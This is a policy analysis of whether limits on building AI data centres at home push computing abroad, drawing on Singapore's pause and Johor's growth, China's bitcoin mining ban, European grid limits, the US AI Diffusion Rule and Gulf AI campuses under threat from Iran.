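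A developer can temporarily avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. This can save a year or more, but GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold all its turbines through 2028. A limit at home frees turbines for buyers abroad, as it does chips, but a grid connection in Virginia can't be used in Malaysia.

Once a foreign site has power, cost is a small obstacle. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70–80% of what a data centre costs to build, and they cost about the same everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late would cost its owner $543 million, while a doubling of the electricity price would cost $441 million. The data centre would be worth 3.5% more in the Emirates than in the United States, but 7.8% less if there were a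 long war with Iran. That risk matters because the Gulf is one of the few places that can build as fast as the United States.

In their model, 5% more revenue makes a data centre worth about 8.5% more. If that relationship is roughly proportional, computing prices would need to rise by a little over 3% to make up for a year's delay. Both price rises in the worked example, 6% and 12.5%, are larger than that. This suggests that foreign supply responds strongly to price over several years, and that the e_s = 4 column is closer to the truth than the e_s = 1 column. But the model assumes that owners can charge $10 an hour for a Blackwell GB200, and almost any cost is small compared with that revenue. If prices fell far, expensive countries would attract less of the displaced capacity.

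### Delay and lasting reduction

The leakage rate depends on when it is measured, because foreign sites take time to open. If a cluster that would have opened at home in January 2027 opens abroad in January 2028 instead, the leakage rate is 0 for the first year and 1 after that. The world permanently loses a year of that cluster's work, but from January 2028 it has as much computing capacity as it would have had otherwise.

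Delay can look like a lasting reduction when capacity is growing quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 100 units would become 330 after a year, 230 of them new. If a limit forces a tenth of the new units to open abroad a year late, 23 are missing and the world has 307, or 7% less. By the end of the second year those 23 are running, but a tenth of that year's 759 new units are missing, so the shortfall is again 7%. The shortfall lasts as long as the limit and the growth do, even though developers eventually build every displaced project.

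A shortfall of 7% is small at that rate of growth, because it delays the world's reaching any given level of capacity by only about three weeks. Someone who wants more time to make AI safe might still value three weeks, but should not describe the policy as a 7% cut in the amount of AI computing the world will ever have.

If chips are the bottleneck, even this delay may disappear, because another company can install the displaced chips in a finished data centre while their original buyer is still looking for a new site.

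### What climate policy suggests

A country that taxes carbon may drive its factories, and their emissions, abroad. Economists have studied this effect, called leakage, for decades. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, pooled 310 estimates from 25 studies. Leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. Charging importers for the carbon in their goods lowered the mean to 6%.

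Most of those estimates came from economic models. Evidence from real policies is mixed. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no sign that Europe's carbon market had moved manufacturing abroad. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in Regional Environmental Policy*, studied a carbon market for power plants in the north-eastern United States and found that higher emissions in neighbouring states offset roughly half of the reduction.

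AI compute probably leaks more than the 14% average. A factory can cut emissions without cutting output, for example by switching from coal to gas, and that part of the reduction needn't push production abroad. A limit on data centres cuts output directly, so customers have to look elsewhere for all of it. Steel and cement are also heavy and expensive to ship, while an AI model's answer can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second. Steelworks last for decades, so their owners keep running them at home even when costs rise. But AI compute is growing 3.3 times a year, so most of the capacity that will exist in two years has yet to be built, and developers can choose where to put it.

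The study of power plants is a closer match because electricity also reaches customers over a wire. But the neighbouring states had gas plants that could run for more hours, while foreign data centres have little spare capacity in 2026. AI leakage would therefore probably start below the 50% leakage for power plants and later rise above it.

The supply of chips is more concentrated than the supply of fossil fuels, which favours a limit on compute. Many countries produce coal and gas, so a government that taxes carbon cannot stop the rest of the world from buying what its own companies no longer burn. Stanford HAI notes that one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A government with influence over that supply could in principle stop displaced chips from going abroad.

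### What global demand means for each aim

High global demand for chips makes it easier to deny them to a rival. Other customers buy the chips that the rival cannot, so Nvidia loses little revenue and has less reason to fight export restrictions. This advantage will shrink if supply catches up with demand, because each refused sale will then reduce Nvidia's revenue.

Who owns the displaced computing and which country hosts it matter more for oversight than how much is displaced. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If an American rule pushes these companies' new data centres abroad, the US government can still place duties on the companies, but a European government that drives them away has no such power over them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that it is easier to inspect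 and regulate a company that has invested heavily in a country than one that serves it from another continent, so a government that loses data centres also loses some of its influence to the new host.

Leakage matters most for a limit on construction, unless the limit has a local purpose such as protecting a city's water supply. A government that wants less AI computing in the world has to give up more at home than it removes globally. On the illustrative figures above, if a bloc with 5% of world capacity gave up 100 megawatts, the world would have 12 to 34 megawatts less. If a country with 70% gave up the same amount, the world would have 29 to 62 megawatts less.

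## What happened when governments limited computing at home?

Limits at home have sometimes pushed computing abroad. The clearest case is Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. In the years after Singapore stopped approving new data centres, Johor went from almost no capacity to about as much as Singapore has. Most of that growth came after the pause ended, and cheap power and AI demand explain much of it. The fastest case involved bitcoin mining, not AI. After China banned mining in 2021, the world's mining power recovered within about six months. In Dublin and Amsterdam, there is better evidence that projects were delayed or abandoned than that they moved abroad.

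### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore's government began reviewing the data-centre industry in 2019 and approved no new sites during the review. Trade minister Gan told parliament in 2022 that the review was complete (*Written reply to PQ on data centres*). Singapore then had more than 70 data centres with about 1,000 megawatts of IT capacity, the power available to the servers. The government still wanted data centres, but because of its climate commitments it planned to choose the most efficient ones.

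Singapore's pause stopped approvals for new data centres, but construction continued. According to JLL's *APPD Market Report Article*, Google opened its third Singapore data centre in August 2022, other cloud companies finished sites that year, and Meta was due to open one in 2023. Singapore therefore kept its existing capacity and lost only some of its growth, though nobody can directly observe how much it would have grown without the pause.

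Johor's growth is easier to see. The table combines counts by several research firms and property consultancies, so small differences between rows mean little. The late-2025 figure is calculated from the 24% growth that *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026) reports for the following half-year.

| Date | Johor, megawatts in operation | Singapore, megawatts in operation |
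|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 (start of year) | About 1,000 |
| 2023 | 94 | No comparable figure |
| First half of 2024 | 231 | 985 |
| 2024, later count | 397 | No comparable figure |
| Second half of 2025 | About 900 | No comparable figure |
| First half of 2026 | 1,110 | 1,118 |

The 2021 figure for Johor comes from w.media's *Johor*, and both figures for the first half of 2024 come from Cushman & Wakefield's *Asia Pacific Data Centre H1 2024 Update* (2024). The later 2024 count is from *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by AMRO, a regional economic research office. The latest figure for Singapore is from The Edge Malaysia's *Johor leads Asia-Pacific data centre pipeline* (2026).

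Johor had hardly any data centres when the pause ended in January 2022. The Singaporean company Keppel had finished the state's first in 2020, and the Chinese company GDS broke ground on its campus there in April 2022. GDS Holdings (2024) told investors that three of its Johor data centres entered service in 2023. Since a site takes a year or two to build, the capacity that opened in 2023 and early 2024, at most a few hundred megawatts, probably reflects decisions companies made during the pause or just after it.

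Developers announced far more data-centre capacity in Johor than they had built. In early 2024, DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024) counted nearly 1,600 megawatts in the state, most of it planned or unfinished. Counts of planned capacity are still unreliable. For mid-2026, Cushman & Wakefield puts Johor's pipeline at 3,088 megawatts and Knight Frank puts it at 8,542, so estimates of displacement based on announced projects could vary widely.

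### Which companies went to Johor

Two specialist operators, Bridge Data Centres and GDS, built most of the early capacity. They had 69% and 23% of what was running in early 2024, according to DC Byte. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba also invested in the state, according to *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Microsoft bought 123 acres in Kulai, and the Singaporean telecoms group Singtel planned a 65-megawatt site with Telekom Malaysia.

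Few of these companies left Singapore. They kept their sites there and put their next, much larger buildings across the border. DayOne, the former international arm of GDS, set up its headquarters in Singapore in 2022 and has since won permission to build there too. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *DayOne breaks ground on first Singapore data center* describes the site as the anchor of a strategy that covers Singapore, Johor and Indonesia's Riau Islands.

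### How much of Johor's growth the pause explains

AsiaOne overstates the effect of Singapore's pause on new data centres when it calls Johor the "overwhelming" beneficiary, with $35 billion of investment. AMRO lists the pause as one of many causes. Malaysia also has the lowest average electricity price of the five large South-East Asian economies AMRO compares, spare generating capacity, plenty of water, little earthquake risk and generous tax breaks. It is acceptable to both American and Chinese companies. Johor adds cheap land and a short connection to Singapore's undersea cables.

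Malaysia also made building quicker. White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia’s data centre boom?* reports that a fast-track scheme cut the wait for an electricity connection from 36–48 months to 12. This would have appealed to developers in a hurry even without the pause in Singapore.

Fulcrum's *Data Centres Johor's Next Frontier* calls the pause the catalyst for the boom, which seems about right for the early years. The pause gave developers a reason to look at Johor before the state had any record of hosting large sites. Once a few had built there, others could follow with less risk.

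Singapore's policy may also have had an effect beyond the pause itself, because approvals stayed scarce after 2022. BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (August 2026) reported that the credit-rating agency Fitch considered Singapore's latest award of 200 megawatts well short of what developers had sought. Fitch expected much of the unmet demand to go to Johor.

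Even a generous estimate of the capacity displaced from Singapore leaves most of Johor's growth unexplained. Suppose that, without limits, Singapore would have built another 500 megawatts by now, a 50% increase on its 2021 capacity, and that all of it went to Johor instead. That would account for less than half of the roughly 1,100 megawatts Johor has added. Dividing Johor's growth by Singapore's loss would give a leakage rate of 220%, as if the pause had caused the region to build more than it otherwise would have.

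AI accounts for a good part of the remainder. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company statements that one AI campus in Johor grew from 50 megawatts at the end of 2024 to 240 in January 2026. That increase of 190 megawatts is roughly 27% of the 710 or so that Johor as a whole added between the 2024 count and mid-2026. AI's share of the state's growth was at least that large, because other sites there also run AI. By October the campus had reached 473 megawatts.

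The share of Johor's data-centre capacity used for AI is probably impossible to determine precisely. Malay Mail (2025) reports that companies leased 260 megawatts there in the first half of 2025, with social media platforms taking 61%. Those platforms may want the servers for videos or for AI. In March 2024, William Huang, the head of GDS, called AI a big factor in Johor's demand, then told an analyst on the same call that customers kept their uses confidential.

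Chai (2026) traces Malaysia's data-centre boom from 2017 to 2026 in *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, and attributes it to AI-driven events abroad and the Malaysian government's piecemeal responses to them. He also thinks that Chinese workloads in Johor may rival American ones once rented halls are counted, and that US chip controls gave Chinese tenants a reason to come that was unrelated to Singapore.

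Johor is now running into limits of its own. AMRO reports that the state rejected about 30% of data-centre applications between June and October 2024, and late in 2025 it banned two categories of data centre that use a lot of water. Residents of southern Johor have protested against one complex. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that developers were asking more about Thailand, which had 859 megawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in mid-2026. Limits in one country can thus lead to limits in the next, as the industry moves there and outgrows the local supply of power and water.

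### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. About every ten minutes, one miner wins and receives newly issued bitcoin. The machines cannot run AI models, but mining is a useful comparison because anyone can estimate the network's total computing power from how quickly miners solve the puzzles. This power is called the hashrate and is usually measured in exahashes (10^18 guesses) per second.

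In June 2021 the Chinese government cracked down on Bitcoin mining. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the world's hashrate, the computing power used for mining, fell by 38% that month. It had almost recovered by December 2021, to 194 exahashes per second, and reached a record 248 in February 2022.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where cryptocurrency mining takes place, using location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their winnings.

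| Share of world hashrate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | About 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* shows that China's share of Bitcoin mining had fallen a long way before the ban. American mining was also growing quickly, from 15.7 exahashes per second in January 2021 to 26.2 in June. Some of the later American growth would have happened without the ban, with new machines that had never been in China.

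The August figure of zero for Chinese bitcoin mining is almost certainly wrong. In September, the reported figure jumped to 30 exahashes per second, 22% of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) describes it as unlikely that miners could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. It suggests that many had kept mining in secret, using virtual private networks to appear to be in other countries, and later took less care to hide their location. Germany and Ireland had suspiciously high reported shares at the time, with no known mining industry to explain them.

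The world total recovered partly because Chinese miners disobeyed the ban, and not only because machines moved to places like Texas and Kazakhstan, as the usual account has it. The network gained about 67 exahashes per second between August 2021 and January 2022. When each country's reported share is converted into hashrate, China accounts for about 40 of these and the United States for 28, while the other countries together lost a little. Some of China's 40 had probably already been running in August under a false location.

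Kazakhstan's gains in cryptocurrency mining did not last. Mining there peaked in October 2021, and then power cuts and an internet shutdown forced miners to stop for a time. The government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered operators. A country that takes in a large industry in a few months may not have the electricity to keep it.

The ban also seems to have made mining dirtier. In a 2022 *Joule* article, De Vries, Gallersdörfer, Klaassen and Stoll estimated that the renewable share of bitcoin's electricity fell from about 42% in 2020 to 25% in August 2021, and that carbon emissions per unit of electricity rose by about 17%. Miners in China had used hydropower in the rainy season, while Kazakhstan relied mainly on coal. A shift to dirtier power is plausible, but its estimated size is doubtful because hidden Chinese miners were making other countries' shares of mining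 look too large in August 2021.

### Dublin and Amsterdam

Ireland restricted data centres' access to the grid. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether a new data centre would be in an area short of power, and whether it could generate its own electricity when needed. EirGrid, which runs the transmission network, then indicated that it would not offer new connections around Dublin until about 2028. Companies with existing contracts could still build and expand. The Central Statistics Office found that data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024.

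As in Singapore, Ireland's limit affected new projects but not earlier ones. Some developers tried to stay by asking for gas connections to generate their own power. That would keep the computing in Ireland but shift the burden from the electricity grid to the gas network.

Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped permitting new data centres in July 2019. They allowed them again a year later, with restrictions on location and power use. In February 2022 the Dutch government paused permits for the largest sites nationwide, except in two areas in the north where Google and Microsoft already had data centres. The policy deliberately steered large projects to another part of the country.

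The best-known data-centre project cancelled in the Netherlands was a campus that Meta planned in Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. Meta dropped it in 2022 after opposition in the national parliament. It announced a data centre in Talavera de la Reina, Spain, the same year, but there is no public evidence that this replaced the Dutch one. A company of Meta's size plans many sites at once, so the timing alone does not prove that the project moved.

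Richardson and colleagues' collection of data-centre projects outside the United States allows a rough comparison. Reports mentioned setbacks for 27% of the projects in Ireland and 25% in the Netherlands, compared with 30% in Malaysia, the main beneficiary of Singapore's pause, and 25% in France. A setback can be anything from a delay to a cancellation, so these figures don't show how many projects were cancelled. But they suggest that developers who leave a restricted market may be just as likely to face setbacks in the next one.

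Little European capacity has visibly gone abroad, and technical obstacles do not explain why. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models what would happen if developers put data centres wherever power was available and sent the computing over networks. Construction costs would fall by 44–47% and energy costs by 17–20%. Tightening the response-time limit from 100 milliseconds, as in the main case, to 50 would increase the share of capacity still delayed by only about 3%.

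The model leaves out data security and energy security, which may be why European customers keep their computing at home. Its results on emissions are more mixed than those for bitcoin. Moving computing to better sites cuts emissions from new data centres by 38% worldwide, but moving it from Europe to North Africa adds 16.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

No one appears to have published a list of where the projects rejected in Dublin and Amsterdam were eventually built, so it is unknown how much of that capacity went to other countries. The safest conclusion is that the limits slowed growth near the two cities and, in the Dutch case, concentrated large sites in the north.

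### From Memphis into Mississippi

American towns and counties can also lose a project to their neighbours. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* lists a 180-day pause in Coweta County, Georgia; a six-month one in Prince George's County, Maryland; and a permanent ban on larger data centres in Groton, Connecticut. The institute, which campaigns for tighter limits, argues that developers may move to the next district with weaker rules.

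The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives only one example of a project that actually moved. It describes a data centre project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line to Mississippi. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced the $20 billion Mississippi data centre in January 2026.

xAI kept its Memphis data centres open, so it is too strong to say the company moved. Colossus 2 has since become one of the largest data centres in the world. No law in Memphis limited the amount of computing. Opponents there objected largely to pollution from the gas turbines that powered the chips, and xAI had already put turbines for Colossus 2 across the border in Mississippi. It could do this because Tennessee and Mississippi regulate air permits separately and the turbines can be a few kilometres from the chips.

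The case is more useful as evidence of how easy a short move is. The company could keep its staff and suppliers, and it needs no export licence to move chips from Tennessee to Mississippi. A short move can also defeat a rule with a purely local purpose. Singapore's pause at least kept the extra load off Singapore's grid, but people in Memphis still breathe the exhaust from turbines just over the state line.

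### Why mining machines moved faster than AI campuses can

Mining recovered in about six months, but the AI campus at Nusajaya in Johor took up to 19 months from clearing the land to running its first 50 megawatts, and about 40 months to reach 473 megawatts. It took this long even though Johor had cheap land, a supportive government and fast grid connections. The property firm JLL estimates that 57% of data-centre projects worldwide had delays of at least three months in 2025.

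Hardware explains part of the difference. A mining machine is about the size of a shoebox, draws about 3 kilowatts and needs only an ordinary internet connection. Each machine works independently, so an owner can put a few hundred in a shed or a shipping container and switch them off when electricity is short. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 40 times as much power and needs liquid cooling. A training cluster needs hundreds of these racks, connected by fast links, in a building designed for them.

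Bitcoin also rewards miners who replace lost capacity. The network issues new coins at a nearly fixed rate, however many machines compete for them, so after the hashrate fell by 38%, each remaining machine could expect about 1.6 times (1 / 0.62) as many new coins as before. Miners everywhere had an immediate reason to plug in old machines and buy new ones. They didn't need to find customers, whereas an AI company that takes over a competitor's work has to win the customers first and may need permission to move their data.

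Finally, China's ban covered machines that were already running. Miners were left with idle equipment that lost value every week, and they could sell it, ship it or hide it. Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam restricted new sites but let existing ones continue, so nobody had idle servers to move. The closest AI equivalent to China's ban would be an order to switch off existing clusters. Their owners would be in as much of a hurry as the miners were, but would have trouble finding space. In mid-2026 only 0.7% of Johor's rentable data-centre capacity was vacant. Even if that rate applied to all 1,110 megawatts in the state, it would leave about 8 megawatts, enough for roughly 4,000 Blackwell chips.

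## Can a government limit what its own companies build abroad?

A government can limit what its companies build abroad if it can attach conditions to the chips or to the parent company. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required authorised American operators to keep at least half of their AI computing inside the country. The US government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. It now relies on government agreements and licences with mostly unpublished conditions for the largest projects in the Gulf. Once a data-centre campus is running, American officials can cut off its supply of new chips and give orders to its American tenants, but the host government controls the building and the electricity.

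### Home or abroad

A trained AI model is stored as files of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. People with physical access to the servers have more ways to copy them than a hacker in another country. A government can vet the staff of a data centre at home, inspect the site and get a court order to shut it down. It also doesn't have to worry that another government will use the data centre as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

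BIS made a security case of this kind in the preamble to its AI Diffusion Rule, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces. BIS cited official assessments that advanced models could support cyberattacks, assist mass surveillance and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. It also expected large economic and social benefits abroad if vetted companies ran the models under secure conditions.

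The first argument for building abroad is that a site in the Gulf can get power sooner than many sites in Virginia. Foreign customers also want capacity nearby, and may turn to Chinese suppliers if American ones refuse. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes a "compute marathon" in which the United States has to build with partners overseas, mainly in the Gulf, to outscale China.

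This argument assumes that foreign campuses add to the computing on America's side. They do when electricity is the bottleneck, but not when chips are. It also assumes that the US government could rely on these campuses in a crisis, which depends on who controls them.

### Tiers and national ceilings

The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send the most powerful chips anywhere, then made exceptions according to the country. The rule's text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan, Germany and Norway. Companies from these countries or the United States could import chips into any of them without a numerical limit. BIS would presumptively deny licences for exports to Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) counts as 23, including China.

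Every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates, got a national ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval below the ceiling and refuse applications above it. A country's ceiling could rise by up to 100% if its government gave Washington security assurances.

Large data-centre companies could avoid the national ceiling by becoming "validated end users", which BIS would vet once instead of licensing each shipment. A company with national status could build in one country at a time, within its own allowance, if that country's government had an arrangement with Washington. A company with universal status could build almost anywhere, but it had to come from the United States or one of the 18 allies.

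| Limit | TPP | As H200s | As Blackwell Ultras |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's yearly orders without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| National ceiling | 790 million | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| National ceiling, doubled | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 26,300 |
| One national operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 269,900 | 71,200 |
| One national operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 | 84,400 |

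The ceilings were tighter than they looked because BIS fixed them in total processing performance (TPP) while chips were getting faster. A country that planned for 49,900 H200s would have reached its limit with 13,200 Blackwell Ultras. Its total computing performance would have been the same, but a much smaller share of the growing world supply.

### The shares that operators had to keep at home

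BIS limited the share of chips that universal operators could put in different locations, rather than setting a fixed ceiling. It calculated that share from all the chips an operator owned, including those of its parents and subsidiaries.

| Location | Limit | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| United States and the 18 allies together | At least 75% | At least 750,000 |
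| All other permitted countries together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one of those other countries | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

The company could put 250,000 chips in Japan and Norway and another 250,000 in countries outside the allied group. It would have to spread the second 250,000 across at least four countries, because three could hold only 210,000. A Japanese company would face the 25% and 7% limits but would not have to keep any chips in the United States.

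The shares applied to computing power, so the company could own fewer chips abroad if they were newer than the ones it kept at home. If its American sites held 500,000 H200s, for example, it could own only about 132,000 Blackwell Ultras overseas.

Under the 50% limit, a company could have kept expanding abroad as long as it also expanded at home. The limit would have mattered most if something had stopped construction at home. A company with 600,000 chips in the United States and 400,000 abroad could then have added only 200,000 more abroad. A rule of this kind could therefore prevent much of the construction that a domestic limit would otherwise push abroad.

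It had two large gaps, though. The shares covered only chips that the operator owned, so capacity rented from a foreign company did not count. They also applied only to companies that wanted universal status. A company that built only in the United States and allied countries did not need that status, and could have put 90% of its chips in Norway.

BIS regulated frontier training more directly, aiming to keep it in friendly countries while letting inference spread. Validated operators needed its permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the United States and its listed allies, or to rent out computing for such training to companies from outside those countries. The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, except those trained with less computation than it would take to match the best openly published model. Operators could still run models for customers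 abroad, and could adjust an existing model abroad if this took no more than 25% of its original training operations.

### Why companies and governments objected

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 allies. The European Commission complained that the rule restricted some member states and their companies, and argued that the EU was a market for American chips and not a security risk. In countries like India and Poland, the rule also favoured foreign cloud companies over local ones. An American universal operator could build data centres there without counting towards the national ceiling, while a local company had to share that ceiling or wait for its government to reach an arrangement with Washington.

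Nvidia argued that the rule would hold back innovation and weaken America's position by pushing customers to other suppliers. The rule also required operators to report their chips twice a year, meet security standards written for sensitive US government systems, and give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new location. National operators had to provide customer lists and explain how they would prove that the chips had stayed in the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

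The Trump administration repeated these complaints. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations.

BIS promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. It sent a final rule for White House review on February 26, 2026, but had withdrawn it by March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS removed the old text from the regulations in its November 2026 rule on rented chips, where it stated that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

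BIS has not replaced it with a similar limit on the share of computing that companies can put abroad. An American company can now put as much of its computing as it likes in Norway or Japan. Even in the five countries that the November rule singles out, it only has to file reports, as long as its customers aren't Chinese.

### The Gulf campuses

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have to negotiate with Washington for their chips. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* had already suggested that new chip restrictions could give the United States leverage in trade and other talks.

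During President Trump's visit to the Emirates in May 2025, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Its developer is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, reports that the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology.

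The campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8 that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. They were entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nineteen months after the announcement, buildings for 4% of the campus's planned capacity were complete, and none were in normal operation.

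Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, announced plans in 2025 for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, and later for a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI.

The chip approvals are much smaller than these plans. In late 2025 the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. At about 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, each company's full allotment would use 70 megawatts, which is about a third of the capacity of G42's first two buildings and 4% of Humain's goal for 2030. The power use and both shares would double if Commerce was counting complete GB300 units, which contain two GPUs each. American tenants can also apply for licences for their own chips.

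G42's approval was not obviously looser than the rule it replaced. The approved 35,000 Blackwell Ultras come to 2.1 billion TPP, almost three times the old national ceiling for countries like the UAE. But under the old rule, G42 could have had twice the approved amount by the end of 2026 as a national operator. The full plan, however, would have conflicted with that rule. A gigawatt powers about 500,000 Blackwell chips, and a universal operator could have put that many in one such country only if it owned about 7 million worldwide.

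Commerce says that both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS will monitor, but does not say what these conditions are. The Middle East Institute raises the option of publishing them, which would help other governments and companies understand what Washington expects. Publication would also let outsiders judge whether the conditions are as strict as those in the AI Diffusion Rule.

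It is also unclear who will use the machines. Larry Ellison of Oracle, a partner in the project, says Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced models. OpenAI was expected to take 20% of the campus but had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware). G42 says the work is going as planned. A Chinese company could not lawfully rent more than a few hundred of the newest chips there without a US licence, because the November rule on rentals applies worldwide.

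### What Washington could still compel

If relations between the two governments broke down after the first gigawatt was running, the US government could act fastest by giving orders to the American tenants. OpenAI could delete its model weights, stop its jobs and close accounts from California in a few hours, as long as it still had network access to the machines. This would protect the models but leave several hundred thousand working chips in the hall.

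Washington has much less direct power over those chips if G42 owns them. It could revoke licences, put G42 on the Entity List, and forbid American companies to supply parts, software or repairs, but none of these steps would immediately stop the chips from working. The Emirates' promised investments in American data centres might give Washington more leverage, because a US president can freeze foreign assets in the United States during a national emergency.

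Denying a host country future chips would become a severe penalty over time. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a campus that gets no new chips will see its share of it fall by about 90% in two years. This gives a host that hopes to be an AI power for decades a strong reason to keep its agreements, but much less reason to one that needs the computing for a single urgent project or expects to lose its chip supply anyway.

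A government's control over a campus abroad depends heavily on who owns it. If an American company owns and operates the whole campus, the US government can give orders to the people running every machine. With G42 as the owner, the US government has to rely on promises from a company that the Emirati national security adviser controls. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar weakness. It required operators to have procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, but a private company cannot stop the host country's army from taking them.

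### What the host could do

The host could seize the chips or order local staff to keep them running for someone else. Five hundred thousand Blackwells are equivalent to about 1.25 million H100s, nearly half of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Zakaria estimated for all Chinese companies. The chips would need spare parts and skilled engineers, but could probably do useful work for years.

If the host only wanted to stop the work, it could cut the power. This would be simple in the Emirates, where the state dominates the electricity system. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand. Even without any hostile motive, the government might well put homes and desalination plants first in a shortage.

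The host could also use ordinary law to demand access to data, require a local licence to operate, or have a court order a company to honour its contracts with local customers. An American tenant might then have to break either Emirati or American law. American officials could punish the company more easily than Emirati officials could, but its staff in Abu Dhabi would risk arrest.

The US government is safest settling these questions before the chips ship. It can have them delivered in stages, so that the host always has more to lose by breaking the agreement, and require that an American company hold the encryption keys for the models. Approving 35,000 chips at a time for a campus that could hold far more may give the US this kind of leverage, whether or not officials intended it.

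### The war with Iran

In 2026, the greatest danger to Gulf data centres came from a third country, Iran. After the United States and Israel attacked it in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services, said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a site in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026).

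Cloud companies divide a region into separate zones so that one can take over when another fails. The strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* says this caused the usual recovery plans to fail. Amazon said at the end of April that repairs would take several months. In September it told customers to move their data to other regions and gave no date for recovery. By then cruise missiles had also hit the Bahrain site.

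These were general cloud sites, but Iran has also threatened the AI campus. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes an April video in which Iran's Revolutionary Guards showed Stargate UAE and promised to attack technology infrastructure if the United States struck Iranian power plants. Iran also claimed to have damaged an Oracle data centre, but the Emirates denied it.

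American ties may have increased the danger. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington turned data-centre investment into a loyalty test and then used the sites for military purposes. The campus is also near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. But Iran also attacked refineries and tourist attractions, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN story published by Egypt Independent. A data centre with no military customers might therefore still have been a target simply because it was expensive.

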